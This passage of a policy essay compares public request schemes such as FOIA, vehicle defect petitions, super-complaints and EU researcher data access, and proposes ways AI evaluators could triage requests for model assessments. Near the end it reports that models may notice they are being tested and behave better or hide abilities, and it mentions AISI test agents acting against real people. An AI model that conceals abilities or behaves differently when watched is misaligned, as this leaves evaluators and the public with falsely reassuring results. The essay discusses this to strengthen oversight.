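This is a good model for AI assessments on paper, because a small agency can turn down work it has no time for, but in practice NHTSA has been very slow. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited a sample of its cases from 2018 and 2019. Preliminary evaluations had stayed open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Engineering analyses had averaged 1,001 days against a target of one year. According to autoevolution's *NHTSA fails to meet investigation deadlines, just one of its multiple problems*, the agency missed its deadlines in 26 of the 27 cases from those years, and in 7 of 8 from 2021.

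Those samples included several kinds of investigation as well as defect petitions, so petitioners may not have caused the delays. But the audit shows that an investigator can run late even with the power to refuse requests.

Such delays can cost lives. By June 2013, when Chrysler announced a recall of Jeeps whose fuel tanks could catch fire in rear crashes, NHTSA had counted 51 fire deaths. Claims Journal (2014) reported that Clarence Ditlow, a car-safety campaigner, said at least 31 people had died in such crashes after the petition about the Jeeps. Chrysler maintained that the vehicles were no worse than comparable ones. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, thought complex petitions might need more than 120 days. She suggested that Congress allow longer deadlines but take money from the agency or from its administrator's salary if the agency missed them. Taking it from the agency seems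 unwise, because an agency that is late for lack of investigators would then have less money to employ them.

NHTSA also takes ordinary complaints from drivers, which are easier to make than petitions. Critics said the agency had received thousands of complaints about General Motors cars with defective ignition switches and failed to connect them. Someone would similarly have to connect different hospitals' complaints about the same AI model.

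### Two schemes open to a chosen few

*General functions of the CMA*, a part of the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, lets certain consumer groups make a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), alleging that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days that says whether it will act. Some sector regulators have the same duty.

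Only designated bodies, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can make a super-complaint. The government can designate only bodies that appear to represent consumers and meet published criteria, according to *Super-complaints guidance for bodies seeking designation as super-complainants*. Each designation also requires secondary legislation. When Consumer Scotland applied, the government held a public consultation, which closed on 30 October 2025, and the evidence included two years of accounts to show that the body was independent (Business Companion's *Consultation on Consumer Scotland's super-complaint application* (2025)). Most of the vetting therefore happens once, before a body's first complaint, and the regulator can then concentrate on the evidence in each complaint.

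Rankin (2024), in *How Super-Complaints Have Shaped UK Legislation and Regulation*, credits super-complaints with exposing mis-sold payment protection insurance, card surcharges and the higher prices that loyal customers pay, but adds that many consumers have never heard of the scheme. That matters less than it would under FOIA, because Citizens Advice can complain on their behalf.

There is no readily available official total of super-complaints, but several things keep the number down. Few bodies can make them, each has a reputation to protect, and each complaint needs a reasoned case about a market, not just one customer's bad experience. The drawback is that nobody has to respond to a problem unless a designated body takes it up.

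The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also accepts requests only from committees, subcommittees and members of Congress, according to its *The Report Process*. It gives first priority to work required by a law, resolution or committee report, then to requests from senior congressional leaders and committee leaders, and last to requests from individual members. GAO officials also talk to congressional leaders about which subjects are in heavy demand, to help match the work to GAO's available staff.

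Under rules from 2004, since replaced by GAO (2017), the US Government Accountability Office generally told members of Congress within ten days whether it would take a request, so an individual member could expect a quick refusal rather than a long silence. The office also kept a limited part of its resources for investigations its head wanted to start.

Ranking requests by who sent them is easy, since it takes seconds to see who signed a letter. But it can put a committee chair's minor question ahead of a new member's important one. A similar ranking for AI assessments would probably put a security ministry's request ahead of the hospital's, regardless of the evidence.

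GAO has another advantage that would be hard to copy. Congress both requests GAO's reports and sets its budget, so Congress can pay for more auditors if it wants more reports than the office can produce. A hospital that requests an assessment of a frontier model has no such control over the number of evaluators.

### The right that nobody has used

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry out the inspection.

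An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The council has 41 members, so at least 31 would have to vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The council normally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. In April 2018, a gas bomb dropped from a government helicopter killed about 43 people and injured more than 500 in the Syrian town of Douma. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory".

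One reason is probably that states have easier options. The OPCW can investigate alleged use of chemical weapons under other provisions, or when its director-general decides to, and can deploy a team in less than 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). Another is that a challenge is an accusation. A government that makes one may have to reveal its intelligence, and may face a challenge in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim it was innocent.

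States still prefer milder requests. In November 2026 the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces and asked for an independent OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It also cited Ukraine's own investigation, which used a method that OPCW staff had confirmed met their standards. The British government asked Sudan to finish its own inquiry into alleged attacks there, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

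The inspectors might lack the money to answer a demand if one came. The OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November and planned to pause its operations in December, mainly because the United States hadn't paid its full share, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

### Researchers who want platforms' data

Of the six schemes, the one in the EU's Digital Services Act is most like testing an AI company. Article 40(4) lets researchers ask for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As with a frontier model, a company holds the information and may not want to share it, so the Act has a public authority decide who gets it.

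Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. That is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It expected so many applications that it encouraged researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply in their own country first, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

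Researchers have not flooded regulators with requests for platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Applications opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained any data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved anybody, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

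Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how their request failed. On the day the portal opened, they and a colleague applied for TikTok data about paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of its seven criteria. It said, for example, that they hadn't shown they were independent of commercial interests or adequately justified the data and dates they had asked for. They also hadn't proved that they were researchers, because they sent documents in a language the regulator doesn't accept.

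These applicants all worked at Dutch universities, and two had taken part in a pilot for the scheme. Even so, they think they made the mistake of treating the application like one for a research grant, when it is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and its data protection and security staff. They warn that incomplete applications waste space in "a long administrative queue".

The rules partly explain why the regulators are so careful. An approved researcher receives sensitive data, possibly about millions of people, and the regulator must keep checking that the researcher still qualifies, as Mondaq notes. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform. Still, 49 applications in seven months is very few for regulators across the EU. The scheme may speed up as regulators publish guidance and applicants learn from each other.

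There is evidence that an established body can examine far more requests. A French committee that controls access to confidential government data handles nearly 750 requests a year, covering 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. Researchers apply to one committee instead of to each department. But the departments belong to the same state as the committee, while a social media company has more reason to resist requests for its data.

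Letting the company decide may be worse. Under a separate part of Article 40, researchers can ask platforms directly for data that is already public, and the platforms judge the requests. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) cites a European Commission decision that says X accepted only 4.7% of them. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly over this. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access ahead of Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it sued too late.

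The scheme will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include giving vetted researchers access to data, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. A university team might then be able to ask for OpenAI's internal test results on how ChatGPT answers medical questions, if it could show that the request concerned a systemic risk. The team would get data but not a model to experiment on. The hospital couldn't use this route for its discharge letters, because it uses a different tool.

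### The six schemes side by side

A dash means that no official figure is readily available.

| Scheme | Who may ask | What the body owes | Requests | Share accepted | Backlog or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US freedom of information, fiscal year 2025 | Almost anyone | The records, unless exempt, normally within 20 working days | 1,707,197 | 47% of processed requests led to at least a partial release | 339,671 overdue |
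| US vehicle defect petitions | Anyone | A yes or no within 120 days, with reasons for a no | – | – | 33 of 35 audited cases missed deadlines, but not all were petitions |
| UK super-complaints | Designated consumer bodies | A published response within 90 days | – | – | – |
| US Government Accountability Office | Committees and members of Congress | A decision, generally within 10 days under the 2004 rules | – | – | – |
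| Chemical weapons challenge inspections | Any member state | An inspection, unless three-quarters of the council vote against | Apparently none ever | No request to accept | None |
| EU platform data for vetted researchers | Researchers at research organisations | A decision, which took about 80 working days in one early case | 49 by 19 May 2026 | None approved by mid-September 2026 | The Commission described the 49 as still under assessment in May |

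### Why some schemes drown and others stay empty

The number of people who may ask does not reliably predict how many will. Thousands of academics could apply for platform data, and about 50 did. Apparently none of the more than 190 states entitled to demand a challenge inspection has done so. The effort and risk of asking seem to matter more. A FOIA request requires only a short letter and no stated reason, while an application for TikTok's data can occupy half a university's administration. Demanding a challenge inspection can damage relations between two countries.

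Agencies are swamped with FOIA requests because asking is almost free and the agencies must do the work of responding. Either feature alone would be easier to manage. NHTSA can refuse petitions, so the public can't force it to take on more investigations than it can finish, though it may still open too many on its own. Challenge inspections are hard to refuse, but they have caused no backlog because nobody requests them.

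Super-complaints and GAO requests seem manageable because they come from a few repeat requesters, who would lose some credibility by making a frivolous request. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that FOIA is in trouble, since it comes mostly from the schemes' rules rather than counts of requests. GAO could also have a long backlog of requests from members of Congress that it never reaches. Because GAO ranks requests, such a backlog wouldn't delay its most important work, but those members would still be waiting.

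How hard it is to consider a request also depends on what happens after approval. When a regulator approves a researcher under the Digital Services Act, private data leaves the company, so the regulator checks the researcher thoroughly first. When the CMA accepts a super-complaint, it investigates the market itself, and Which? doesn't need to see any company's secrets. A request for an AI assessment could work like a super-complaint.

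### How far the comparison goes

The biggest difference is the cost of each case. A FOIA request takes little more than half a day of staff time. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing, roughly a thousand times the average cost of a FOIA request. The whole annual FOIA budget would pay for the computing in only about 1,650 such investigations. A scheme that gave people a right to an AI assessment would therefore break down at a tiny fraction of FOIA's volume. FOIA is a better guide to the cost of reading and answering requests, which is ordinary office work that an agency can train people to do.

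Delay also does more harm in AI. Many cars stay on the road for more than a decade, so a recall can save lives even after a 617-day investigation. A frontier model may stay in the lead for only two months, so an equally slow report on it could come out a year and a half after a better model had overtaken it. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited almost four months for a rejection, and even that would have been too slow for somebody worried about a new model.

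FOIA agencies closed only 3% of requests as duplicates, probably because so many people ask for their own files. AI evaluators should be able to merge a larger share of theirs.

The need for access to non-public material may matter more than the number of requests. FOIA agencies hold the records people ask for, and NHTSA can examine a car that anybody can buy, but an evaluator who wants more than the public version of a model needs access that a private company controls. Chemical weapons inspectors and researchers studying platforms are in a similar position. Neither challenge inspections nor Article 40(4) had produced a successful request by September 2026, and in neither case was the reason that too many people asked. Two cases are too few to prove much, and one of the schemes was less than a year old.

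## How can evaluators handle more requests than they can carry out?

Even if the right to request an assessment were narrow, evaluators would have to refuse some requests. They already triage models, much as emergency departments triage patients, but they do not yet triage requests from the public.

### How evaluators choose now

In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing models. It used the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. Among the most serious risks, it favoured those where government has special expertise and nobody else was doing the same work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives weight to models likely to be put to high-stakes uses. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the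 institute could test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Looking for jumps makes sense for new flagship models, but it would probably miss the hospital with the faulty discharge letters, whose trouble started with an ordinary update. The institute did say it would ideally retest models after significant updates.

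The American centre's mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the centre's main concerns, and includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems among its tasks. It contains no criteria for choosing one model over another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that, under Executive Order 14409, the government has published neither a definition of a "covered frontier model" nor criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can check either step.

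METR's choice of what to assess depends heavily on which developers give it access. This helps explain why nearly all its substantial assessments in 2026 concerned OpenAI or Anthropic.

The AI Act sets the grounds on which the EU AI Office may evaluate a model, but it has no rule for which of several eligible models should come first. Some of the office's staff, writing in a personal capacity, have addressed the related question of how demanding an evaluation the EU may require from a developer. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) starts from the EU's legal principle of proportionality. Under this principle, an evaluation must be informative enough about the risk, must be no more burdensome than an equally informative alternative, and must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its value. The paper proposes weighing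 the burden against the latest estimate of the model's risk, which might reflect how many people could use the model. An authority could use the same estimate to rank requests.

### Scoring requests

Staff could score each request for severity, uncertainty and whether a decision depends on the answer. A simple way to combine the three is

score = (chance that the result changes a decision) × (harm avoided if it does) ÷ (staff time).

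The chance of changing a decision depends on uncertainty, since a result that everybody expects rarely changes anything. Suppose one request concerns a harm of 1,000 units, has a 1% chance of changing a decision and needs 20 staff-weeks. It scores 0.5 (1,000 × 1% ÷ 20). Another concerns a harm of 50 units, but has a 40% chance of changing a decision and needs four staff-weeks. It scores 5 (50 × 40% ÷ 4), ten times as much.

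The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly guesses. If the first request had a 10% chance of changing a decision, the two requests would score the same, and I doubt anyone can reliably tell 1% from 10% by reading a letter. Scores are therefore better for sorting requests into a few broad groups than for ranking them individually.

According to AISI, France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to settle at the start which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The Trump administration's suspension of Anthropic's models shows why this matters. The American centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the results had little influence on the decision. Even when a request concerns an important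 decision, it can be a poor use of evaluators' time if the person deciding won't read the report.

The severity of risks is hard to compare across subjects. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes breaking a cyberattack into steps and estimating each step with and without AI help, partly so that evaluators can decide which risks to assess first. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) considers how many people a use affects and how vulnerable they are. By that measure, a model that judges how much personal care disabled people need would be especially urgent to assess, but an evaluator who used only the first method would rarely get to it. The international network of institutes hasn't settled the matter either. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) calls prioritisation essential but leaves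 open what evaluators should put first.

### Filtering requests

Merging duplicates works best if every requester gives the same few facts, such as the model's version, the instructions it was given and what went wrong. A clerk can then group matching requests, much as American agencies remove duplicate requests for records, and a public list of open questions would let the next hospital add its examples to an existing request. Merging takes little effort, but the same symptom can have different causes at two hospitals, so somebody has to check before merging their requests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that risks in foundation models are often transferable, so it may also be worth grouping requests about different models.

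A deadline for replies stops an evaluator from refusing requests by not answering them. The AI Office already has such a deadline for some requests from national authorities, but AISI has none. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting. The committee wanted only a meeting, but a hospital requesting an assessment could hardly expect a faster reply.

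A short standard list of reasons for declining requests would reduce evaluators' work: the request duplicates another, a different body is better placed to do the assessment, no decision depends on the answer, or the evidence is too thin. Evaluators could publish these reasons without naming the requester.

Evaluators should have a deadline for replying to a request, but not for completing the assessment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its agents acted against real people, and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A legal deadline for reports would have pressured it to restart before doing so was safe.

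Fees discourage careless requests if they are high enough to notice. American freedom of information fees are too low to deter anyone, while the EU's charges for the scientific panel's help could deter a small country. A flat fee that covered two staff-days of reading would be trivial for a rival developer but a serious obstacle for a patients' group. A deposit would be fairer if it were refunded whenever the evidence was genuine, even if the evaluator refused the request, and small organisations could be exempt. No realistic fee would pay for an investigation as expensive as the one into the Hugging Face attack.

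Requests could also need a sponsor, a recognised body that reads them first and endorses the good ones. The US Government Accountability Office works roughly like this, since a citizen who wants it to look into something has to persuade a member of Congress or a committee to ask. For the hospital, the sponsor might be a health regulator or a patients' organisation. Sponsorship moves the reading to people who know the subject and whose reputations could suffer if they endorsed bad requests. The reading still takes work, though, and a sponsor may turn down a good request because it is embarrassing or outside its usual interests. Having several possible sponsors would reduce this risk.

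### Sharing the work between organisations

Several authorities can rely on one assessment if they agree beforehand what it should cover. AISI and its American counterpart have tested some models together. The American centre is also helping the General Services Administration with USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies can experiment with AI systems. According to NIST, the centre will help develop ways to evaluate systems in agencies' real work. An agency that uses those methods would not have to invent its own.

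Authorities that share an assessment also share its mistakes. If several had relied on the Hugging Face investigators' first impressions, they would probably all have misread the agents' messages in the same way. For the most serious risks, it may be worth paying two teams to do the same work separately. Sharing also requires permission, which the British lost for a few weeks in September.

Subcontracting helps when only part of an assessment needs a rare skill. METR brought in an outside researcher on contract for the Hugging Face investigation. The Federation of American Scientists suggests subcontracting on a larger scale. The Department of Defense would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by the non-profit MITRE, to check how the government assesses frontier models. These centres have secure facilities and already work with the relevant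 agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from developers.

A research centre's review would still delay the agencies' decision. Subcontracting in general also means more contracts to negotiate and more people who might leak something, and the developer may object to the subcontractor. It adds capacity overall only if the specialist would otherwise be doing something less useful. Borrowing a biologist from another AI evaluator, for example, leaves that evaluator short of biologists instead.

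### Shared software and automated tests

Evaluators can avoid writing a new test for every request by sharing software. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are both available to other evaluators and come with many public benchmarks. The international network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, July 2026), warns that a model may have seen public benchmark questions in training, and that a benchmark every leading model passes can't tell those models apart. Keeping questions private helps with the first problem but makes them harder to share with other evaluators.

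The AI Security Institute's optstop tool, which works with Inspect, cuts repeated tests short. It tracks the range in which the model's true score probably lies, and stops testing when that range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. The institute's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores.

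At the lower figure, an evaluator could run more than twice as many tests with the same computing power. However, AISI got these results on public benchmarks such as maths problems and writing tasks, and the saving depends on how many repetitions the evaluator planned. Long hacking tasks usually get only a few attempts each, so the tool would save less on them. The tool also does not replace the staff who read transcripts.

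Hugging Face describes a similar pattern with smaller test sets. One well-known leaderboard of language models went from 29,000 examples to 180, but shrinking the test set became much less effective when evaluators moved from simple questions to agents. The academic project that spent $40,000 on testing agents paid a little under $2 per run, but it did 21,730 runs.

Evaluators can handle many small requests with automated tests, in which software grades the answers. The NAAIMES guidance recommends comparing the automatic grades with human judgement on a representative sample, and considers automated tests particularly useful for screening alongside regular human review. It also warns that evaluators who automate are tempted to measure whatever is easy for a machine to score. A program can count missing allergies more easily than it can judge whether a letter would confuse a frightened patient.

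Evaluators can screen models cheaply, but they should save money by making the task easier, not by cutting the model's token budget. Mougan and colleagues would begin with simple tests and move to expensive ones if the results were unclear or worrying. Their example is HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the code that contains the security flaw. A model that fails even with this help probably couldn't find the flaw by itself, but one that succeeds needs a harder test, because it may have relied on the help. Even with this approach, AISI regards it as an open question how often its light tests miss something that the heavier ones would find.

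Models that notice they are being tested are a bigger problem for screening. An automated suite repeats similar artificial tasks thousands of times, which gives a model plenty of clues that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than it does in ordinary use, or hide an ability. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues cite research in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* showing that developers can prompt or train models to conceal specific abilities during tests. A falsely reassuring result would give an important request low priority, and nobody would look at it again.

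Evaluators can reduce the danger by checking a random sample of the reassuring results by hand, testing with material from real use, and looking inside the model where they have access. The hospital's request is one of the safer ones to automate because the test would use real notes, with patients' details removed, and so would look much like the model's normal work.

### Sending requests to the right body

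A January 2025 memo by Thurnherr and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers who should build an evaluation: a government institute, an institute working with contractors, an independent group with a grant, or the AI company itself. The memo proposes first finding out who is capable of building the evaluation, then choosing the most suitable of those.

Four of the memo's criteria concern the risk: the expertise needed, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent it is, and how strongly the builder wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily others could verify that the evaluation works. Among the capable candidates, it favours whoever would be quickest and sufficiently independent. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, it matters more that a public body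 could detect a bad evaluation.

For example, a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may need classified information and deep access, so government institutes should build it themselves. A study of whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology needs neither, so governments could fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify.

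The same criteria would work fairly well for routing requests. Answering the hospital's question requires clinical knowledge and the public version of the model, but no secrets, so a university hospital could do it. A question about a safeguard against hacking would go to AISI, or to a specialist firm with the developer's consent.

Routing would need a few more criteria, because the memo is about building tests, not running them for a requester. The chosen body must have staff free, work in the right language, and be one whose answer the requester will accept. The memo's criteria also don't rank requests, so they can't help AISI choose between ten requests that all belong with it. The memo does suggest that public bodies negotiate access for outside evaluators. That would make routing much more useful, since a capable university is of little help if the developer won't give it access.

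### Ten requests and two assessments

Suppose ten requests arrive in the same week, and a team has staff for two short assessments this month. The severity scores are illustrative.

| Order | Request | Severity (1 to 5) | Decision that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer wants a score for its model's maths, for use in advertising | 1 | None outside the company |
| 2 | A hospital reports discharge letters that omit allergies | 3 | Whether to keep the tool after a trial, in three weeks |
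| 3 | A security ministry asks whether an open-weight model could attack power grids | 5 | None stated, and anyone can already download the model |
| 4 | A second hospital reports the same omissions | 3 | Whether to buy the tool, in six weeks |
| 5 | A biologist asks whether a model helps people culture a pathogen, which two evaluators tested last month with the same result | 5 | None, unless a third test disagrees |
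| 6 | Sierra Leone's health ministry asks whether a clinic chatbot gives safe advice in Krio | 4 | Whether to sign a contract, in three months |
| 7 | An equality body asks whether a recruitment tool ranks women lower | 3 | Whether to bring a case, in four months |
| 8 | A regulator asks whether an update weakened a model's safeguards against hackers | 4 | Whether to demand a fix, in four weeks |
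| 9 | A third hospital reports the omissions | 3 | Whether to keep the tool, in six weeks |
| 10 | A city council asks whether its parking-permit chatbot is accurate | 1 | Whether to launch it, in two weeks |

"First come, first served" selects the developer's advertisement and the first hospital. The rule is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but it selects the hospital only because that request happened to arrive early. It misses every request with a severity of 4 or 5 and favours organisations that have their requests ready first.

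A team that takes the most severe requests first would choose the ones about the power grid and the pathogen. But the open-weight model is already public, and two evaluators have just answered the biologist's question, so the team would spend its whole month on work that may change nothing. Meanwhile, the regulator would have to decide about the safeguards without help.

The rule "pending decisions first" selects the parking chatbot and the first hospital. Both requesters get an answer in time to use it, but the parking chatbot displaces the regulator's question, which is much more serious and due only two weeks later. People would also soon learn to invent deadlines.

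I would merge the three hospitals' requests, set aside any request whose answer would change nothing, and then choose the most serious of the urgent ones. The team would answer the hospitals' shared question and the regulator's. The council can check its own chatbot by asking it about parking permits, and the equality body probably needs a statistician more than a frontier-model evaluator.

The choice between requests still depends on how well people write them. If the security ministry had explained that grid operators would bring forward expensive repairs should the model prove dangerous, its request would have displaced the hospitals', because a decision would depend on the answer. An evaluator should therefore phone the ministry to ask what depends on the answer before refusing its request.

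### Who loses under triage

Sierra Leone's request can wait this month, but it may have to wait next month too if two more urgent ones arrive. By the time it becomes urgent, with the contract three weeks away, there may be no time to find nurses who speak Krio. The international network agrees that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. But such a test takes longer to prepare, which lowers its priority under any score that divides by staff time.

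Affected groups without technical evidence face a similar disadvantage. A patients' group might know that something is wrong with the letters but not which model wrote them, so a reader would rate its request as unlikely to change anything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers often come from different groups and places than the people AI harms most. If evaluators mainly accepted requests from well-equipped organisations, they would lose much of the variety that makes outside assessment valuable.

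Helping people write their requests is the protection that takes the least effort. An adviser could spend an hour asking the patients' group for examples and dates, and find out from the hospital which model it uses. The evaluators could also accept requests in plain language and do the technical classification themselves.

Evaluators could also reserve a share of their capacity, perhaps one assessment in five, for requesters who rarely win under the normal rules. A lottery among requests that meet a minimum standard would be a fair way to fill these places, since any scoring rule would probably favour the usual winners again. Reserved assessments have to replace other work, not add to it. In the simple queue model, if a team already accepted eight assessments a year, adding two reserved ones would double the average time to complete one, from three months to six. Because the reserve displaces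 other requests, unused places should return to the general pool.

Letting requesters appeal a refusal would catch some mistakes, such as a wrong assumption that two hospitals had the same fault. Someone who didn't handle the original request should review the appeal. Appeals should be limited to factual errors and new evidence, because appeals about priorities could create a second backlog. If the team refused 90 requests, one requester in ten appealed and each appeal took two staff-days, the appeals would take 18 staff-days.

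People who don't know that an AI system has harmed them won't know to request an assessment, so evaluators also need some time to look for problems on their own initiative. Evaluators could publish how many requests they accept and refuse from each kind of requester and each country, so that outsiders can see whether the same groups keep being refused.
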